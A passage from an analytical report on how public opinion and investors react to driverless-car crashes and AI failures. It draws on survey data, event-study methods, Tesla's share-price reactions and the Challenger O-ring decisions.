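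The Cruise crash is a better test because it involved a driverless car and received heavy news coverage. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit the pedestrian and then dragged them forward as it was pulling over. A few months later, 66% of drivers were afraid of self-driving cars, according to CollisionWeek's *AAA Survey Says Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists* (2024), two percentage points lower than before the crash.

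The share of drivers who said they were afraid had little room to rise. Only 9% trusted the cars in 2024, and someone who was already afraid could become much more afraid without changing their answer. The crash may also have stopped fear from falling. Still, not every serious incident has produced a jump like the one in 2018. The five-point fall to 61% in 2025 is within the margin of error.

More recent polls from another firm show opinion improving during a run of bad news. In September 2025, 25% of American adults were enthusiastic about the development of driverless cars (YouGov, 2025). Over the following months, federal investigators opened their inquiry into Waymos passing stopped school buses, Waymo announced a recall, and the NTSB held its hearing on the fatal Ford crashes. By May 2026 the share was 32% (YouGov, 2026), a rise slightly larger than chance would usually produce. Robotaxis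 were spreading to new cities at the same time, so good experiences and familiarity may have outweighed the news.

*Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2026) uses a survey that asked the same questions every summer. It found that changes in drivers' attitudes differed by type of automation. Drivers increasingly preferred Level 2 systems, which they saw as safer and trusted more. They became less comfortable with the idea of riding in robotaxis and fully automated private cars, but more comfortable with fully automated trains and subways.

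The decline may partly reflect a change in the sample. The Foundation analysed only drivers who were at least somewhat familiar with vehicle automation. As that group grew, it probably included more people who were less interested in the technology and warier of it, which could lower average comfort even if no individual became less comfortable. The growing preference for Level 2 is also less reassuring than it seems, because drivers are prone to stop supervising those systems.

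### Opinion in 2026

Pew found that 71% of American adults would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, including 43% who would be "not at all comfortable". Only 7% would be extremely or very comfortable. The market research firm JD Power, working with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, combines comfort and willingness to buy into an index from 0 to 100. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) puts the index at 37 in 2023 and 39 in both 2024 and April 2026. Over the last two years of that period, the share of people who could correctly identify full automation rose from 43% to 58%, so understanding what the technology is hasn't made people like it more.

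People's answers depend heavily on what they would be risking. In the same survey, 54% highly trusted a self-driving car to pick up food, but only 31% highly trusted one to transport children. The highest-scoring item in the index was comfort with self-driving trucks carrying goods, at 46 points, yet only 16% were comfortable sharing the road with self-driving semi-trucks.

The pollster YouGov asked people in eight countries how comfortable they would feel riding in a self-driving car. These totals combine the "very" and "fairly" answers reported in Auto Express' *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (2026).

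| Country | Comfortable | Uncomfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 43% | 44% |
| Poland | 39% | 41% |
| United States | 31% | 63% |
| Spain | 30% | 61% |
| Italy | 28% | 61% |
| France | 26% | 64% |
| Germany | 26% | 65% |
| Britain | 20% | 73% |

Incidents don't seem to be the main cause of discomfort with driverless vehicles. The best-known crashes happened in the United States, yet the British are much warier than Americans, although robotaxis only began appearing in London after the city's transport authority licensed them in August 2026. News of American crashes reaches Britain, but it also reaches Poland, so it may not explain the British attitude. Concern about work may matter more than safety in Britain, where more than 60% of people expected driverless vehicles to have a negative effect on jobs.

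University of California San Diego researchers found that Americans who knew more about automated vehicles were more willing to ride in them but also more likely to think the vehicles would disrupt jobs and worsen inequality, according to KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* (2026). A better crash record wouldn't ease the worry about jobs and might even strengthen it, because a safer car can replace more drivers.

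Cox Automotive, which provides services to car dealers, got the most favourable results of 2026. It found that 55% of Americans were open to using robotaxis and that 18% already had. Pew Research Center (2026) found that only 5% had ridden in a driverless car. In Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, only 5% had recently used such a service, according to MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026). Use is unlikely to be more than three times as common nationally as it is there, so Cox probably reached an unusually interested group, and its 55% may be too high for the same reason.

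### Why riders are more comfortable

Pew found that 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of people who hadn't. People who are already comfortable are more likely to take a ride, so this gap doesn't prove that riding makes people more comfortable.

In a group of 10,000 adults who match Pew's results, 200 of the 500 who have ridden are comfortable, as are 475 of the 9,500 who haven't. So 30% of the 675 comfortable people have ridden, compared with 3% of the 9,325 others. Riding could therefore have no effect on comfort if comfortable people were about nine times as likely to try it. That is a large difference, but not an absurd one, because nervous people can easily avoid the service. Wealthier and younger people in big cities may also be both more comfortable and better able to get a ride.

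Marketplace reports that 83% of the riders Cox surveyed said riding had improved their view of autonomous vehicles. This is better evidence of an effect because it concerns change in the same people. But the riders had to remember their earlier views, and because they had chosen to ride, they may have been unusually ready to be impressed. The effect could be much smaller on people who would never order a robotaxi. To measure it, researchers would have to offer free rides to a random half of a group and later survey everyone, including those who turned the offer down.

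Riding in a driverless car may make people more comfortable without making them better informed about rare crashes. Riders mostly learn that the car brakes gently and that sitting behind an empty driver's seat soon feels ordinary.

### Why one crash can count for so much

The psychologist Paul Slovic explained in *Perception of Risk* (1987) why a small accident can cause more alarm than a large one. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little disturbance beyond the victims' families and friends, because people understand trains and learn nothing new from the wreck. A minor accident at a nuclear reactor can have enormous consequences if people take it as a warning of worse to come. Slovic called this "signal potential" and found it was greatest for hazards that people dreaded and felt they didn't understand.

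Some of the public's reaction to incidents is sound reasoning. Human drivers in the US have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles. If someone thinks a new driverless fleet is equally likely to have that rate or one ten times higher, and the fleet has one fatal crash in its first 10 million miles, they should now be about 80% sure that the higher rate is correct, because it makes that result about four times as likely. By contrast, 39,254 people died on American roads in a recent year, and one more death would barely change anyone's estimate of how safe human drivers are.

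The same reasoning implies that a death should cause less alarm as a fleet's record grows. If a fleet had driven 300 million miles with three deaths, a fourth would still leave this person almost certain that they had the safer fleet. A death caused by a Waymo in 2026 should therefore change opinion much less than the Uber death did in 2018, but only among people who know the mileage, which news reports of a crash often leave out.

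*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) describes how journalists, campaigners, officials and friends pass on news of a hazard, such as a crash, and can make it seem larger or smaller. The public's response then has effects such as lost sales and new regulations, which can spread to companies uninvolved in the event. The framework also covers hazards that people play down, probably including ordinary driving. Because it allows for both outcomes, it is better at describing what happened after an accident than at predicting what will happen.

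The response to a Cruise crash is a small example of officials amplifying public reaction. Testa, Ciacci and colleagues, in *Navigating autonomous vehicle crashes*, studied the 433 comments left under Cruise's posts on X between October 2023 and June 2024. The busiest day, with 34% of the comments, was 24 October, when California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the crash. Cruise also posted more that day than on any other, which gave people more to reply to, but those posts still drew more comments each than average.

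### When one system's failure counts against another

Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) found that people generalise more from a machine's mistakes than from a person's. In the 13 experiments reported in *Algorithmic Transference*, volunteers read about errors in government services made by an AI system or a human official. Those who read about an AI error became more inclined to expect another AI system to fail than the others were to expect another official to fail. The researchers attribute this to a belief that AI systems are much more alike than people are.

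Whether it is a mistake to generalise from one automated system to another depends on how alike they are. Two Waymos running the same software are far more alike than any two human drivers, so a Waymo passing a stopped school bus in Austin is good evidence about how a Waymo would behave in Atlanta. It is much weaker evidence about a Zoox, which runs different software. A failure by a Tesla on Autopilot is even weaker evidence about a robotaxi with no driver, because the failure is partly the fault of the human who was supposed to be supervising.

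The 2018 tweets seem to show blame spreading in this way. The share of tweets about Uber that were negative rose by 11 percentage points, from 19% to 30%, while the share for self-driving technology in general rose by 32 points. Part of the gap must come from the many tweets about Uber's ordinary taxi service, which would have diluted the reaction. Some people do tell companies apart, since a few of the Cruise commenters responded to the crash by praising Waymo or Tesla.

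### How safe people want the cars to be

In Cox's survey, 64% of people who had never ridden in a robotaxi said they would want one to be "significantly safer" than a human driver. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) tried to estimate how much safer in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* They presented 499 people with different levels of traffic risk, some for self-driving cars and others for human-driven ones, and asked whether each was acceptable. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human drivers to be tolerable. Half the respondents wanted the risk to be about 100 times lower than it is today.

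Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes makes it about 5.6 times as safe as human drivers by that measure, so it may already meet the lower standard. Nobody can show that a fleet meets the higher standard for deaths, because Kalra and Paddock's method would require 27.5 billion miles without a death, which would take Waymo over 130 years at 4 million miles a week. People may also demand much more safety when answering hypothetical questions like these than they do in practice, because they give up nothing by asking for it in a survey.

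*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) attributes such demands to two biases: people distrust algorithms, and most people think they drive better than average. Someone who believes they are an excellent driver sees no benefit in a car slightly safer than the average driver.

The second belief is a bias only in people who misjudge their own driving. Average crash rates include drunk and distracted drivers, and many people are neither. A careful driver with half the average injury-crash rate would still be safer in a Waymo, if it did as well on their roads, but the 82% reduction would shrink to 64%. If a car were only 40% safer than the average driver, this careful driver would be right to keep driving.

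### What a company says after a crash

Testa and colleagues were mainly interested in whether Cruise's public statements helped its reputation. They sorted its 29 posts on X by strategy, and none counted as an apology. In the first posts, the day after the crash, Cruise mostly blamed the human driver who had hit the pedestrian first and fled. Around the suspension, it began sharing more information, including the full video. It then posted nothing for almost five months before writing about improvements and its plans to resume driving.

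Software rated 59% of the public's comments as positive and 21% as negative. Testa and colleagues conclude that the defensive posts seem to have worked fairly well at first, while it was unclear who was responsible. They describe this as an association, not a causal effect.

Even the association is doubtful, because people who reply to a company's posts are a small and unusual part of the public, and the software scored comments by counting emotional words, which can fail badly on sarcasm. The early comments looked much less friendly when the researchers sorted them by subject. In early October, 27% of the coded comments blamed the car and another 18% asked Cruise for more information, while 20% blamed human drivers. There is also no way to tell how people would have reacted if Cruise had been more open.

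The study's advice to companies doesn't follow from its main finding. The study recommends that they acknowledge a crash quickly, contact the regulator and avoid assigning blame before the facts are known. Cruise assigned blame in its first posts, and the study credits those posts with calming people. The advice still seems a better guide than the finding, because a company whose early account turns out to be incomplete needs people to believe its next one, and because favorable online comments do little to help a robotaxi company that has no permits.

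### Overreaction or reasonable doubt

Fear rose ten points after two crashes within days of each other, though human drivers were killing about a hundred Americans a day at the time. This is some evidence that the public overreacts to single events, as are the experiments on AI errors and the demands for cars 100 times safer than human drivers. But overreaction can't explain why three-quarters of American drivers were already afraid in early 2016, as Automotive Fleet's *75% of U.S. Drivers Fear Self-Driving Cars* (2016) reports, or why the Cruise crash hardly changed the share who were afraid.

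People may reasonably discount what they hear from companies with something to sell. Suppose every company with a safe car calls it safe, and so do 90% of companies with an unsafe one. Someone who thought a car had a 50% chance of being safe should raise that estimate to only 53% after hearing the claim. If an independent inspector passes 95% of safe cars and 20% of unsafe ones, a pass should instead raise the estimate from 50% to 83%. A company can't choose whether the public hears about a fatal crash, so someone could reasonably react to one crash after ignoring ten safety announcements.

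People say that outside checks would reassure them. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *New Polling Data Shows Overwhelming Support for Safeguards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a poll, conducted for the group, in which 81% were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars and 61% thought mandatory minimum government standards would address their concerns. The group campaigns for such standards, so the poll's wording may have favored that answer. When AAA (2020) asked what would make people feel safer in a self-driving car, 47% chose rigorous testing and inspections, 42% chose seeing or experiencing a demonstration, and 72% chose being able to take over. This suggests that many people want control more than evidence.

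People sometimes refuse automated systems for reasons other than safety. In a British poll by YouGov, 85% said they would choose a taxi with a human driver over a driverless one if price and convenience were the same. When the driverless taxi has no advantage in price or convenience, even a slight doubt or a preference for conversation is enough to decide the choice.

On balance, reasonable doubt explains the general level of wariness better than overreaction does, at least among people who have seen no independent figures. Overreaction better explains why a driver-assistance crash makes someone afraid of a robotaxi. If people are discounting sales claims rather than overreacting, the independent studies of Waymo should raise trust in Waymo as they become better known, but not change trust in companies that don't publish their mileage. Most surveys can't detect this because their questions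 are about "self-driving cars" in general rather than specific companies.

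## How investors respond to incidents

Share prices show reactions to particular incidents in far finer detail than a yearly poll does, because each price belongs to one company and can move within minutes of bad news. But they reflect what investors expect to earn, and a fatal crash can leave those expectations without much change.

### How an event study works

A share that falls 5% after a crash might have fallen anyway, perhaps because the whole market was down that day. An event study estimates how much of the move is due to the news. The analyst starts by measuring how the share normally moves with the market. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) does this with about a year of daily returns, stopping two days before the event, and fits a straight line to them:

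predicted return = α + β × market return

The slope β is the share's sensitivity to the market. A share with a β of 1.5 tends to fall 1.5% when the market falls 1%. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the predicted return, and the cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days.

This example covers the three days after one of an invented company's robots injures someone. The company has an α of zero and a β of 1.5.

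| Day | Market | Predicted | Actual | Abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News breaks | −1.0% | −1.5% | −6.0% | −4.5% |
| Next day | +0.4% | +0.6% | −0.9% | −1.5% |
| Third day | +1.0% | +1.5% | +2.5% | +1.0% |
| Total | | | | −5.0% |

If the company was worth $100 billion, the estimated loss is $5 billion. The last step is to test whether chance could explain it. Suppose the share's abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2% on ordinary days. The first day's −4.5% is 2.25 standard deviations from zero, which exceeds the 1.96 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. Over three days the standard deviation grows to 2% × √3, or about 3.5%, so the total of −5% is only 1.4 standard deviations from zero and is not significant. An analyst using a one-day window would therefore report a significant loss, but one using a three-day window would not, even though the three-day estimate is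 larger.

The result can also depend heavily on β. The Barron's article *More Self-Driving Controversy Isn't Bad For Tesla. It's Bad For Everyone* reports that Tesla's shares fell 1.8% after a court verdict against the company over a crash, on a day when the S&P 500 fell 1.6%. With a β of 1, the abnormal return is −0.2%. With a β of 2, the model predicts a fall of 3.2%, so the verdict seems to have raised the price by 1.4%. Neither figure is large for a share as volatile as Tesla's, so Barron's was probably right that investors dismissed the verdict.

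Many analysts add an industry index to the prediction, which distorts the estimated loss when the news also affects other companies in the industry. Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026), in *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*, give the example of Intel, whose shares fell in 2020 when it announced delays to its new chips, while shares in its rival AMD rose. An index containing AMD would make Intel's predicted return too high and overstate its loss. The opposite could happen after a robotaxi death. If the news lowered the share price of every self-driving company, the index would fall too, and analysts would attribute part of the robotaxi company's loss to the industry.

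AI news can also affect share prices in other industries. In February 2026, shares in the publishers Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell after Anthropic released a tool for legal work.

### What AI failures cost shareholders

Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, applied the method to 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. The failures reduced the companies' value, and the losses were worse at small companies and in more recent years. Failures of accuracy did the most damage, followed by safety, privacy and fairness.

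That order makes some sense, because an inaccurate service drives away paying customers, while an unfair one may mostly harm people who were never going to be customers. But the 120 failures were split into four groups averaging only 30 each, so the exact ranking could easily change with another sample.

Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024) report a far larger figure in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* They found that AI incidents cost five American financial firms an average of 21% of their value, and that the wider industry lost 0.13% over three days.

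Five firms are too few to support a general claim. The average would be the same if one firm lost 80% and the other four lost 6.3% each, and the typical loss would then be less than a third of that average. If the five losses had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the 95% margin of error would be about 37 points either way, so the data would be compatible with no loss. The firms with AI incidents also had higher bankruptcy risk and weaker cash flow than other firms. Some of them may already have been in trouble, so their losses could reflect other bad news rather than the AI incident.

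### The longer record of cyberattacks

In a cyberattack, as in an AI failure, a technical fault suddenly becomes public and customers may suffer, but there are many more cyberattacks to study. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali (2025), in *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News*, examined 776 attacks on US listed companies from 2012 to 2022. The average company lost $309 million in market value on the day of the news and $619 million over three days. Companies attacked for the first time lost more than repeat victims.

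*Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, a preprint by Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues covering the same years, found an average abnormal return of −0.89%. This was significant well beyond the 1% level by the ordinary test, but not after they made two corrections.

One correction accounts for share prices varying more than usual when there is news. Comparing an event with the variation on ordinary days makes too many results look significant. The other correction accounts for events that overlap. If hackers hit several similar companies in the same week, those companies' shares will tend to move together, so treating them as independent overstates the evidence.

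Even a weak connection between events can matter a lot in a big sample. With n events, a standard deviation of σ and an average correlation of ρ between them, the standard error of the average is

σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

For example, in a study of 800 events where returns have a standard deviation of 4%, the standard error of the average return is 0.14% if the events are independent. An average loss of 0.89% is then over six standard errors from zero. If the average correlation between the events' returns is 0.02, the standard error rises to 0.58%, and the same loss is 1.5 standard errors from zero.

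The results of the two cyber studies are closer than they may seem. Companies lost money on average in both, and failing a significance test does not show that there was no loss. The largest companies also strongly affect the dollar figures. Maréchal and colleagues put the median loss for US companies at $123 million, far below the averages that Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali report.

Some kinds of incident still stood out after the corrections. Data breaches cost companies 1.3% on average, or $1.9 billion, and incidents at health companies cost 5.2%. In both cases, customers have a strong reason to leave or sue.

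### Do markets price the social risks of AI?

Investors might also react to a risk before any incident happens. In *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, Ceccarelli and Wang (2026) looked at share prices around the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They argue that the release made investors think harder about what AI could do for companies and how it could go wrong, such as through data leaks or discrimination claims. They used existing ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters, to judge which companies would handle those risks badly. They left out technology companies to study the users of AI, not its developers.

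Over about two weeks, companies in the bottom fifth of the ratings had abnormal returns of −2.9%, compared with about +1.0% for the top fifth. The link between ratings and returns was stronger among companies more exposed to AI, and it came mainly from the social part of the rating, especially data privacy and security. Options that pay out if a share collapses also became relatively more expensive for companies with poor social ratings. Analysts didn't change their earnings forecasts for these companies relative to the others, so Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors were demanding a higher return for bearing the risk of a disaster.

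But all of these companies share one event date, so the overlap problem in the cyber studies is even worse here. The chair of the US Federal Reserve signalled slower interest-rate rises on the same day, and American shares jumped. Ceccarelli and Wang control for industry and other company characteristics, but poorly rated companies may still have responded differently to that news. A second test eases this concern somewhat, because poorly rated companies again did worse when OpenAI's board unexpectedly removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023.

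Returns after the ChatGPT release are harder to reconcile with their explanation. Among companies with high exposure to AI, a portfolio that bought the poorly rated ones and bet against the well rated ones gained around 55% in 2023 and 2024. Ceccarelli and Wang see this gain as consistent with compensation for risk. But a small rise in the return investors demand is enough to lower a share price by 4%. If a share is worth its yearly dividend divided by that return, the return only has to rise from 4% to 4.17%. The extra return over two years would then be about a third of a percent, so nearly all of the 55% must have some other cause.

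The study is fair evidence that investors noticed AI's risks to the companies using it, but much weaker evidence of how large they thought those risks were. Investors also don't reward every mention of AI. In *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?*, Keil, Martin and Schiereck found an average return of −0.176% over three days after 526 AI announcements by large European companies.

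### The missing studies of driverless cars

There doesn't seem to be a good event study of driverless-car crashes, but researchers have studied other kinds of transport accident. *On the Stock Market's Reaction to Major Railroad Accidents* covers 26 accidents involving listed North American railways between 1993 and 2003. In a student thesis, *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices*, Stephan found no significant effect from 201 American car recalls between 1980 and 2016.

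Investors' responses to driverless car incidents are difficult to study through share prices because few of the companies involved have had a share price that depends on the cars. Uber was still private when its test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. Waymo belongs to Alphabet and Zoox to Amazon, both so large that a robotaxi incident would hardly affect their share prices, and Cruise belonged to General Motors.

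There are also too few serious crashes to measure their effect on share prices reliably. If a crash cost a company 0.3% of its value on average and its share price had daily noise of 2%, a researcher would need about 170 independent crashes for the average loss to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. Tesla is the best remaining company to study because its value depends heavily on self-driving, but its well-known fatal crashes involved driver assistance.

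### Tesla in 2016

Joshua Brown died on 7 May 2016 when his Tesla, driving on Autopilot, hit a truck in Florida. The public learned of it on Thursday 30 June. Tesla's shares dropped from $212 to $206 on Friday morning but climbed above $216 by the end of the day, according to Loomis and Task (2016), in *Elon Musk Says Autopilot Death ‘Not Material’ to Tesla Shareholders*. The crash seems to have cost shareholders 2.8% by the morning low and nothing by the close, though the market was also rising that morning, so some of the recovery may have been unrelated to Tesla.

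Tesla's share price became part of an argument about whether the company should have disclosed Brown's death to investors. Eleven days after the death, Tesla and Musk had sold over $2 billion of shares at $215 each without mentioning it. Companies have to tell investors about "material" facts, roughly those that could affect the share price. Musk said the market's reaction had shown that the crash wasn't material. But Gandel (2016), in *Tesla Said an Autopilot Crash Would Be ‘Material’*, found that three days after the crash, Tesla had warned in a filing that even a single fatal Autopilot accident could be material to its business. The Columbia law professor John Coffee thought Tesla should have disclosed the death earlier, and said the lack of a fall in the share price proved little because Musk had so much influence over the shares.

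Coffee was right that one day's closing price couldn't settle the question. The shares rose more than $10 from Friday's low to its close, so the day's other trading could have hidden a real loss of 1% or 2%.

Investors may also have had decent reasons to stay calm. Morris (2016), in *What Tesla's Fatal Crash Means for the Path to Driverless Cars*, reports that analysts called the death a "headline risk" and that, by most accounts, the truck made a dangerous turn across oncoming traffic. Tesla said it was the first death in 130 million miles of Autopilot use, and one death over that distance gave investors little reason to change their view of the technology. The marketing professor Scott Galloway said people were looking for excuses to love Tesla (Business Insider's *The Tesla Autopilot crash is 'a blip on the radar'*), which would also explain the steady share price.

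### Tesla in 2018

Walter Huang's crash on Friday 23 March 2018 looks like the opposite case. Tesla's shares hardly moved on the Monday, then fell 8.2% on Tuesday and 7.7% on Wednesday (Shepardson, 2018, *Tesla shares dive again, stung by fatal crash, credit downgrade*). CleanTechnica's *Tesla Stock Crashes After Model X Fatality & Fire* put the fall at nearly 5% and attributed it only to the federal investigation of the crash.

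There was plenty of other bad news:

- On Monday evening, Arizona's governor suspended Uber's self-driving tests, as Korosec (2018) reported in *Uber’s Self-Driving Vehicle Tests Have Been Suspended by Arizona’s Governor*.
- On Tuesday, the NTSB said it was sending investigators to the Tesla crash, and a Citigroup analyst wrote that Tesla might be struggling to turn shoppers into Model 3 buyers. Nvidia also suspended its own self-driving tests that week.
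- Late on Tuesday, the credit-rating agency Moody's downgraded Tesla because of slow Model 3 production and a shortage of cash.
- On Friday, with the stock market closed for Good Friday, Tesla said that Autopilot had been on during Huang's crash.
- Over the weekend, Musk joked on Twitter that Tesla had gone bankrupt. By Monday, analysts expected it to have missed its delivery targets, according to Fortune (2018).

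Autoblog's *Tesla shares fall sharply for second straight day* (2018) places Tesla's downgrade after Tuesday's fall in the share price. The downgrade therefore can't have caused that fall unless investors expected it, but it could explain much of Wednesday's. Ben Kallo, an analyst at the bank Baird, said on Tuesday that the negative mood was "really about the Model 3 production", according to the Los Angeles Times (2018).

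The choice of window changes the answer as well. The table uses actual price changes, without subtracting the market's movement.

| Window | Share price | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 27 March | $304 to $279 | −8% |
| 27 to 28 March | $304 to $258 | −15% |
| 27 to 29 March | $304 to $266 | −12% |
| 27 March to 2 April | $304 to $252 | −17% |
| 27 March to 3 April | $304 to about $267 | −12% |
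| Monday 2 April only | $266 to $252 | −5% |

Monday's share price move, in the last row, is hard to attribute to the Autopilot announcement alone, although Monday was the first chance to trade on it. BNN (2018) reports that technology shares had suffered particularly that year as the market fell, and Monday was also the day of the delivery worries and the first trading day after Musk's joke. Tesla's shares then gained nearly 6% on Tuesday, when the company announced that it had built 2,020 Model 3s in a week, as Reuters reported in *Tesla says no need for capital raise as Model 3 output rises* (2018). That rise suggests production mattered a great deal to investors.

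An event study could remove the market's movement from these figures, but it couldn't divide a single day's fall among the crash, the Model 3 and the company's finances. Minute-by-minute prices might help if each piece of news came out at a different time. The crash probably contributed to Tuesday's fall, but any precise figure for its share would be a guess.

### Why a suspension can matter more than a death

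Most of the value of a self-driving company lies in profits it hasn't made yet. A simple formula shows which news should affect that value most:

V = p·G·e^(−rT) − L

Here p is the chance that the company succeeds at scale, G is what success would be worth, T is the wait in years, r is the discount rate and L is what the company owes for the harm it causes. If p is 0.3, G is $1 trillion, r is 10% and T is five years, V is about $182 billion before any liabilities.

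| Change | Loss | Share of V |
|---|---|---|
| A $250 million liability | $0.25 billion | 0.14% |
| A one-month delay | $1.5 billion | 0.8% |
| A one-year delay | $17.3 billion | 9.5% |
| p falls from 0.30 to 0.27 | $18.2 billion | 10% |

A year's delay costs shareholders as much as 69 liabilities of $250 million each. Investors who ignore a death but react strongly to a suspended licence may therefore be judging the financial effects correctly, even if their response seems callous.

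Investors should also react a little to the death itself, because it might lead to a suspension. If a death brings a 2% chance of a one-year suspension, the expected cost to shareholders is $350 million on top of the $250 million, for a total of 0.33% of V. Nobody would notice a fall that small among the ordinary movements of a volatile share. If the regulator then does suspend the licence, the share price absorbs the other 98% of the suspension's cost at once and falls by over 9%.

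Investors may also see a suspension as evidence that the cars are less reliable than the public record implies, because regulators can demand data that the company hasn't published. That would lower p as well as lengthen T.

One Tesla case fits this account. Morningstar reports that the company's shares were down around 5% when NHTSA opened an investigation into 11 crashes in which Teslas had hit vehicles at emergency scenes. The crashes had already happened, so the main news was the regulator's involvement. Morningstar's analyst nevertheless left its fair value estimate for Tesla unchanged at $570 a share. But this is a single fall, not adjusted for market movements, and an investigation is much milder than a suspension. The formula is a better reason to expect a strong reaction to suspensions than any share-price evidence so far.

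### Sensible discounting or overoptimism

Investors can be rational to react only slightly to a fatal crash. They may have already priced in some deaths, and they may expect courts to award little. McIntyre (2026) reasons this way in *Why Tesla Fatal Accidents Don’t Matter To The Company’s Success*, noting that buyers keep choosing Teslas and that courts have largely rejected claims that the company is liable, even as NHTSA investigates 58 incidents. If he is right about both, L is small and G is safe.

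Overoptimistic investors would also react very little to an incident. Suppose an incident is 20% more likely at a company whose technology will fail than at one whose technology will succeed. An investor who initially put the probability of success at 0.3 should lower it to 0.26, which reduces the value of the shares by 12%. An investor who started at 0.95 should lower it only to 0.94, a loss of 1%. The second investor has updated correctly, so any mistake is in the initial estimate.

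The size of the reaction can't show which of the two explanations is right. If investors underestimate incidents, the shares should keep doing worse than predicted over the following months as the costs emerge. Maréchal and colleagues cite research by Lending, Minnick and Schorno (2018) that found abnormal returns of −3.5% in the year after data breaches, which suggests that investors do miss some of the cost at first. A loss of that size would be almost impossible to detect at a single company, because a share with 2% daily noise has about 32% noise over a year.

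Another approach is to work backwards from the price. If the company in the example traded at $400 billion, investors who agreed about G, r and T would need a p of 0.66 to justify it. Someone who put p at 0.3 would call that wildly optimistic, but an investor with the same p could pay the same price if they thought success was worth $2.2 trillion. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Appetite for Destruction* (2023) describes Tesla's high share price as dependent on "an unbounded sense of optimism among investors". Musk's record of missed dates is a good reason to suspect that T, at least, has often been too short, but it would take years to prove that the price was wrong.

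An abnormal return shows only that investors changed their minds. The textbook chapter *Event Studies* describes evidence that share-price reactions to takeover announcements had no correlation with how much value the deals later created. Investors' first reactions to a crash could be similarly poor guides to its eventual cost.

### Harm that stays out of the price

The formula has no term for harm. An injury to a pedestrian affects V only if a court makes the company pay (L), a regulator slows or stops it (T or p), or customers leave (G). When all of these effects are weak, a company can hurt many people while its share price stays steady.

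The risk of losing customers does especially little to protect pedestrians, because they can't take their business elsewhere after a frightening incident as passengers can. Liability also offers limited protection, because if the damages exceed what the company is worth, the victims or their insurers bear the rest.

A product can harm people for years before its maker's share price reflects the harm, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. The cars polluted far more than the law allowed, while software hid this from official tests. The pollution affected the share price only after American regulators exposed the cheating in September 2015. Even the companies that supplied Volkswagen with parts and materials lost an average of 2.69% of their value in the following week, according to *Shareholder Value Effects of the Volkswagen Emissions Scandal on the Automotive Ecosystem*.

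Tesla's share price was just as uninformative in May 2016. The investors who paid $215 a share didn't know that Brown had died, so the price couldn't reflect his death. Musk later argued that the crash didn't matter to Tesla's value. Autopilot's safety didn't depend on whether he was right, or on the fall in Tesla's share price in March 2018.

A company's share price can fall when it makes its product safer. Suppose a robotaxi company's cars cause $2 billion of injuries to other people each year, and the company pays for a tenth of that. Better brakes would halve the injuries and cost $300 million a year. They would spare other people $1 billion of harm but save the company only $100 million in payments, so its annual profits would drop by $200 million. Investors who understood this would mark the shares down on the day the company announced the brakes, unless the brakes also won over customers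 or regulators.

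## How confidence in scaling weakens safety decisions

Managers often treat past success as proof of safety, even though they see failures that passengers and investors never hear about. The faster they expect their organization to grow, the more they lose by waiting. In one well-documented case, NASA managers knew for years about a fault in the space shuttle's booster rockets but kept flying until it destroyed Challenger in January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

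### How NASA came to accept the damage

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the space shuttle's boosters. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings. A 1977 test showed that the joint opened under pressure when it should have closed, and a NASA engineer called it "unacceptable" to leave the design unchanged. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into a ring.

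NASA's idea of acceptable damage then changed in stages:

- **December 1982 to March 1983.** NASA's booster managers conceded that the backup ring might not seal, which meant that the failure of one ring could destroy the shuttle. NASA waived its own rule requiring a backup less than a week before the next launch.
- **March 1984.** Two rings had burned on one flight. Thiokol calculated that gas could burn away 0.090 inches at most, and a laboratory ring had sealed with 0.095 inches missing. NASA kept flying with a margin of about 5%.
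- **February 1985.** After the coldest launch so far, with the joints at 53°F, Thiokol found soot behind the main rings. It judged that the condition "is not desirable but is acceptable."
- **June to July 1985.** Inspectors found a ring from an April flight with 0.171 inches burned away. It had never sealed, and the backup had started to burn too. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, placed a formal constraint on launches and then waived it for every later flight.

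Mulloy issued the waivers because he thought an old leak test had missed a faulty ring, and that testing at higher pressure would catch the next one. But the higher pressure also blew holes in the putty that protected the rings. As NASA raised the test pressure on the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage at those joints went from 12% to 56% and then to 88%.

Challenger launched with its joints at about 31°F. The night before, Thiokol's engineers had warned that cold would stiffen the O-rings. The managers looked only at the flights with damaged rings, which had temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, and saw no pattern. The Commission later included the undamaged flights and found damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones would be well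 under 1%.

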